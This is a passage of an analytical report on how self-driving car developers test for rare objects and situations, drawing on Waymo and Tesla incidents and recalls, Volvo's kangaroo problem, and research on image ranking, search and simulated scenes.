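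In late November 2025, another Waymo car in San Francisco killed a small, unleashed dog. These deaths do not show that Waymo's cars hit animals more often than human drivers do. A New York Times article in the AI Incident Database quotes the city's animal agency as saying that cars kill hundreds of animals there each year. Many drivers never report hitting a cat, so a rate for human drivers would be hard to calculate.

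### Gray kittens at night

Tesla has kept its robotaxis off the road late at night partly because of animals. On October 3, 2026, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced that the Austin service would close at 11 p.m. instead of 10. Musk said the main remaining problem was to avoid running over pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark" (Potter, *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*).

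Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras, which need enough light and contrast to separate an animal from the road. Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, argues that lidar and radar would solve the problem. Lidar would help, since it works in the dark and does not depend on color, but it might still miss a small animal at a distance. With the same pulse spacing as in the chain example, a kitten ten inches long and six inches tall would reflect nearly 40 pulses at 30 feet but only about three at 100 feet, few enough for the software to discard.

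Nine days later, Musk called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" while promoting a Tesla update for detecting animals at night (Price, 2026, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’ as robotaxi rivals clash*). The comparison is unfair without mileage figures, especially because Waymo's cars drive through the night and Tesla's Austin robotaxis did not. Still, if Tesla's software was missing animals in the dark, limiting the hours was a sensible precaution because it kept the robotaxis out of the most difficult conditions while engineers worked on the problem.

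### Taking a system to a new country

A large-animal detector that works well in Sweden can be of little use in Australia. If a detector prevented half of all collisions with other animals but none with kangaroos, it would prevent 50% of animal collisions in Sweden. ITS International cites the NRMA as saying that kangaroos are involved in 80% of animal collisions in Australia, where the same detector would prevent only 10%. Tests on Swedish data would not reveal this weakness, because those data contain no kangaroos.

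Calibration, the remedy Volvo's manager had in mind in 2013, may be enough when a new animal differs only in appearance. But hopping violates an assumption used to estimate distance, so adding thousands of labeled kangaroo photographs would not necessarily correct the estimate. Public collections of rare road objects, some of which include animals, have the same limitation if they contain only still images. Engineers need video of kangaroos hopping, both by day and at dusk, with independent measurements of their true distance.

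Developers should also test other animals that leave the ground. When a deer leaps across a road in Sweden, the same formula will give the wrong distance because the deer's feet are in the air. If Volvo had tested leaping animals there, it might have found at least part of the problem before going to Australia.

Volvo found the problem during development, so it could work on it without waiting for crashes, although 18 months of research did not produce a reliable detector. Volvo also knew which animal to study, because Australian drivers were hitting more than 20,000 kangaroos a year, resulting in over AU$75 million in insurance claims. Waymo would have had no similar statistics about pickups being towed backwards with their wheels turned.

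## What testing by object type can find before release

A developer that knows which object to test, as Volvo did with kangaroos, still needs examples of it. Suppose a chain across a driveway appears in one of every 100,000 recorded images. To collect the 300 or so independent examples needed to show a miss rate below 1%, the developer would have to review about 30 million images. It can review fewer by ranking the images by risk or searching them for a named object, or it can generate the scenes artificially.

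### Ranking images by risk

Hüger designed RISC (Risk-Informed Slice Coverage) for developers with more images than people can check. A program tags each image with the risk slices it belongs to, adds up the weights of those slices and puts the images with the highest totals first. In the August 2026 test on pedestrian detection, the weights were 0.23 for a pedestrian close to a vehicle, 0.19 for darkness, 0.15 for a small or distant pedestrian, 0.11 for glare, 0.08 for a crowd and 0.05 for blur. An image of a distant pedestrian beside a parked van would score 0.38.

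The ranked images contained a missed pedestrian far more often than random ones, 98.5% against 34.0%, but most of that gap comes from how Hüger counted misses. A miss counted only if the image belonged to a slice, and only 366 of the 1,000 images did, so random samples could average no more than 36.6%, however badly the detector performed. A typical random sample of 200 would have about 73 images in a slice, and Hüger's had 68 images that were in a slice and contained a miss. That suggests a miss rate of roughly 93% among random images in a slice, not far below the 98.5% for the ranked images, so the ranking mostly helped by excluding images that could not count. A random draw from the 366 images in a slice would have been a fairer comparison, but Hüger did not include one.

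A more serious weakness is that the tags for crowds, small pedestrians and pedestrians near vehicles came from the same detector that Hüger was testing. If the detector finds nobody in an image, the program cannot apply any of those tags, and the image scores zero unless it is dark, blurred or full of glare. Yet an engineer would especially want to see the images in which the detector missed everyone. Hüger acknowledges that the tags may share the detector's errors. The problem would be worse with chains, because a detector that cannot find chains gives the program nothing to tag. Tags from another source, such as notes on a map or records of when a safety driver took over, would avoid this dependence on the detector.

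Ranking can also leave out a rare condition. The top 200 included all 122 images with a pedestrian close to a vehicle and both night images, but none of the three with glare. An image with only glare scored 0.11, lower than any of the 249 images with a small pedestrian. A simple set of hand-written rules that Hüger ran for comparison picked all three glare images. Hüger suggests reserving part of the sample for each slice, which would have included the glare images, though three are too few to judge the detector on.

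### Searching for a named object

Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAD*, measured how well software can find rare objects in a large collection of driving images. The researchers, from Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University of Applied Sciences, combined 423,798 images from 11 existing datasets. Annotators checked every image by hand for 90 rare kinds of object and scene. This took more than a minute per image, or over 7,000 hours across eight months. At that pace, checking 30 million images for chains would take half a million hours.

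The training and validation sets hold 344,966 images, but 30 of the 90 classes appear in fewer than 250 of them, some in fewer than 50. Coverage also depends on which dataset a developer uses. KITTI, one of the 11, has examples of only 47 of the classes outside its test set.

A good search tool would save most of that labor. Embacher and colleagues gave eight models a written description of each class and had them rank the images by how well they matched it. The best model, NARADIO, reached a mean average precision of 14.27%, where 100% means that every image of the class ranks above all the others. If a class appears in 100 images, NARADIO's first 100 results would contain about 18 of them on average. The best score for searching with example pictures instead of words was 8.31%.

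When the researchers searched for cows, all eight models put at least one road sign with a picture of a cow among their top five results. Small objects were much harder to find than large ones. One model, BLIP2, scored 13.51% on the largest third of the objects and 1.45% on the smallest third.

The 90 classes cover only some of the objects in the crashes and recalls:

| Object in the cases | Nearest SearchAD class | Best score of any text search |
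|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | Traffic cone | 60.7% |
| Dog | Dog | 29.7% |
| Police car | Police vehicle | 27.5% |
| Towed vehicle | Car trailer | 18.2% |
| Fire engine | Fire vehicle | 16.9% |
| Flashing emergency lights | Active emergency lights | Under 3% |
| Cat | Cat | 0.2% |
| School bus, articulated bus, chain, gate, utility pole, kangaroo, pedestrian pushing a bicycle | None of its own | None |

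The scores for the rarest classes depend on very few images, so small differences between rows mean little. But all eight models score poorly on emergency lights. This makes the lack of night images of those lights harder to fix, because a developer may own such images and be unable to find them.

A search tool with low scores is still useful, because a person can throw out the wrong results. If one result in ten is correct, an engineer who needs 300 images of chains has to look through 3,000 results, which takes about four hours at five seconds each. The more serious problem is the images that the search misses. Search tools find large objects more easily than small ones, so a slice built from their results will contain too many large, close examples. A detector will probably do well on those too, so its score will overstate its performance on the road.

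### Generating the scenes

If the recordings contain too few examples, a developer can generate more. In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which generates artificial drives as both camera images and lidar data. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can depict things that Waymo's cars have never encountered. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tornado, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

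Engineers can use the model to change the weather or time of day with a written request, rearrange the road and other road users, or send the car along a different route from the original. These changes would suit many tests that might have caught earlier failures, such as simulating the same parked fire truck with its lights on and off. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a scene with lidar data. A developer could therefore use Australian drivers' videos to test how a car responds to real kangaroo movements, although the lidar data would still be artificial.

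There is little public evidence that success in these scenes carries over to the road. Waymo says its software masters complex situations in simulation before encountering them in traffic, but its announcement contains no figures on how often the software handled the generated scenes correctly or whether it behaved the same way in real ones.

Artificial sensor data can be too clean. A thin chain reflects only a few lidar pulses at 100 feet, and the model generating the data has to estimate how many. If it generates too many, the software will detect the chain in simulation and miss it in a real driveway. Simulated motion can also be wrong. For example, a model trained mostly on videos of ordinary trailers might incorrectly show a badly towed pickup swinging back into line. A simulator can supply the thousands of varied floods needed to show that failures are rare, but the result applies to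 simulated floods and may not hold for real ones.

Waymo could check how well its simulator predicts real collisions by recreating the 16 collisions with chains and gates that led to its 2025 recall. It would run the software each car had at the time and count how many of the collisions recur. A later pass in the same simulator would be strong evidence if 15 recurred, but weak evidence if only four did. Waymo would also have to recreate encounters in which the car avoided a collision, because a simulator in which the car hits every gate would reproduce all 16 collisions too. Waymo does not appear to have published such a comparison.

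### Can a list of object types keep up?

On April 20, 2026, about ten weeks after Waymo showed its simulated flood, one of its empty cars reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed but drove into it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and defined the defect as vehicles slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads.

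Waymo's list of object types clearly included floods, since the software could detect them. But its demonstration took place in a cul-de-sac, where traffic is slow, and the defect concerns faster roads. Waymo could have run thousands of similar floods without triggering the fault. It has not explained why speed mattered. The planner may have miscalculated the danger of the water relative to the danger of stopping in fast traffic, much as it miscalculated the harm of hitting a utility pole. Water depth is also hard to judge because cameras and lidar show the surface, so a two-inch puddle can look much like a two-foot flood.

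Freeway construction zones have caused more trouble. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, as Fox News reported, and its cars started entering closed roads and lanes the following spring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the incidents in April and May, and Rivers those in the autumn:

| Date in 2026 | Cars or incidents | What happened |
|---|---|---|
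| April 11 and 19 | 6 | Cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| May 18 | 7 | Cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes |
| November 9 | 3 | Cars entered an active construction zone |
| November 10 | 1 | A car drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were holding back traffic |

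The April and May incidents involved different mistakes, although a list of object types would put both under "construction zone." In Phoenix, the software did not recognize the closure signs. In the Bay Area, Waymo said, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. Testing whether the software could detect traffic cones would have helped little, because software can detect every cone in a row and still steer between two of them.

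Waymo's June update addressed both recognition and priorities, and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Every driverless car had it by June 29. Like Waymo's first school-bus update, it was not enough, because incidents still occurred in the autumn. It is unclear whether the update helped, because the published count starts on October 1 and there is no comparable figure for the summer.

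On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns the closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo had no final remedy yet. The other concerns intersections where a person is directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. Waymo had already finished updating its cars on November 6.

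A test slice of officers directing traffic would very likely miss that fault if the officer stayed in view the whole time. The software lost track of something important when it went out of sight, which may also have happened with the cat under the robotaxi in San Francisco. A slice of objects that disappear for a few seconds could have exposed both problems, but no list of object types would include such a slice.

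Any engineer or language model would think of the things involved in these 2026 cases, such as floods, cones, closure signs and police officers. Hüger had GPT-5.5 Thinking propose 15 to 25 slices for pedestrian detection, then cut the list by hand. Finding the circumstances in which each type causes a failure is much harder than listing the types, because each added circumstance multiplies the number of combinations.

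Five conditions with two settings each make 32 combinations per object type, or 2,880 for 90 types. To reduce the number of runs, testers often choose them so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once, which takes only six runs for five conditions. But Waymo's pole crash required four conditions at once. Four conditions have 16 combinations, and six runs can cover at most six of them, so the tester would have at best a 38% chance of including the one that caused the crash. A simulator can easily run all 32 combinations, but someone still has to choose the right five conditions.

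Another approach is to look for unusual driving instead of unusual objects. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 20,000 clips from the recordings of Motional, a driverless-car company. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model rated each clip's difficulty from 1 to 10 based on front-camera video. A clip qualified only if an unusual object or event changed what the car did, for example by making it brake, yield or change lanes. Human experts reviewed the clips that scored at least 5 and confirmed 81.72% of them.

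This can turn up objects that nobody thought to list. But the 81.72% measures only how often the model's choices were right. The experts did not review the clips it rated below 5, so the number of rare events it missed is unknown. The rule about behavior may also exclude objects the car fails to notice. If the car does not see a chain, it does not brake, and the clip may not qualify unless a safety driver steps in. The method is therefore better at finding rare objects that the software already handles, or that a human driver handled, than at finding objects the software misses.

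When neither the list nor the fix was adequate, Waymo restricted where its cars could go. On the day of the flood, it kept them off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. NHTSA accepted that as an interim measure but told Waymo to amend its report to describe the actual remedy. In November Waymo took its cars off freeways altogether. Restrictions like these work quickly and don't require engineers to understand the fault, but the company must know where the problem will arise. That is possible with storms and planned roadworks but not with a police roadblock that forms in a few minutes.

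### How a safer fleet can keep making the same mistake

Waymo's overall safety record is good. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, found that Waymo's cars had a crash rate 68% lower than human drivers'. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which Fortune reported in November, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) claimed that the company had cut crashes with serious injuries more than ten-fold, and by September 2026 the company claimed 95% fewer serious crashes.

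These figures count different kinds of crash, so they need not match. The Institute's finding deserves the most weight because it does not come from the company, and it points in the same direction as the others. A mile in a Waymo has very likely been safer than a mile with a human driver on the roads where Waymo operates.

Automated cars can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall and still fail repeatedly on one type of object, because rare situations contribute little to the total. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars had 180, a reduction of 82%. If 10 of the human crashes and 30 of Waymo's were in construction zones, Waymo's cars would be three times as dangerous as human drivers there and far safer everywhere else. Bringing their construction-zone crashes down to the human level would raise the overall reduction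 only from 82% to 84%.

The actual effect on the injury rate has been smaller than that. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents, its cars injured nobody in the 16 collisions with chains and gates, and they are not known to have hit anyone while passing school buses. An injury-crash rate includes none of these events, so Waymo could have had ten times as many without changing its 82% figure. Most of them were still dangerous. For example, a car traveling at speed through a lane where people are working may kill someone even after eleven such incidents in which nobody was hit.

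An average also doesn't show who bears the risk. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a human driver has good reason to look at the overall rate, but the robotaxi's skill at ordinary intersections does little to protect a road worker if it keeps driving into the work zone. When the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from freeways in November, it called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of the workers and equipment in the zones they had entered.

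Even a very long driving record cannot rule out a rare and serious fault. If a type of crash never happened in 270 million miles, its true rate could still be as high as about one per 90 million miles, and a growing fleet covers that distance faster every year. The record is even weaker evidence about new conditions. Waymo's 270 million miles end in June 2026, so they include less than eight months of public freeway service. For part of that time, Waymo had restricted its freeway driving because of the construction zones.
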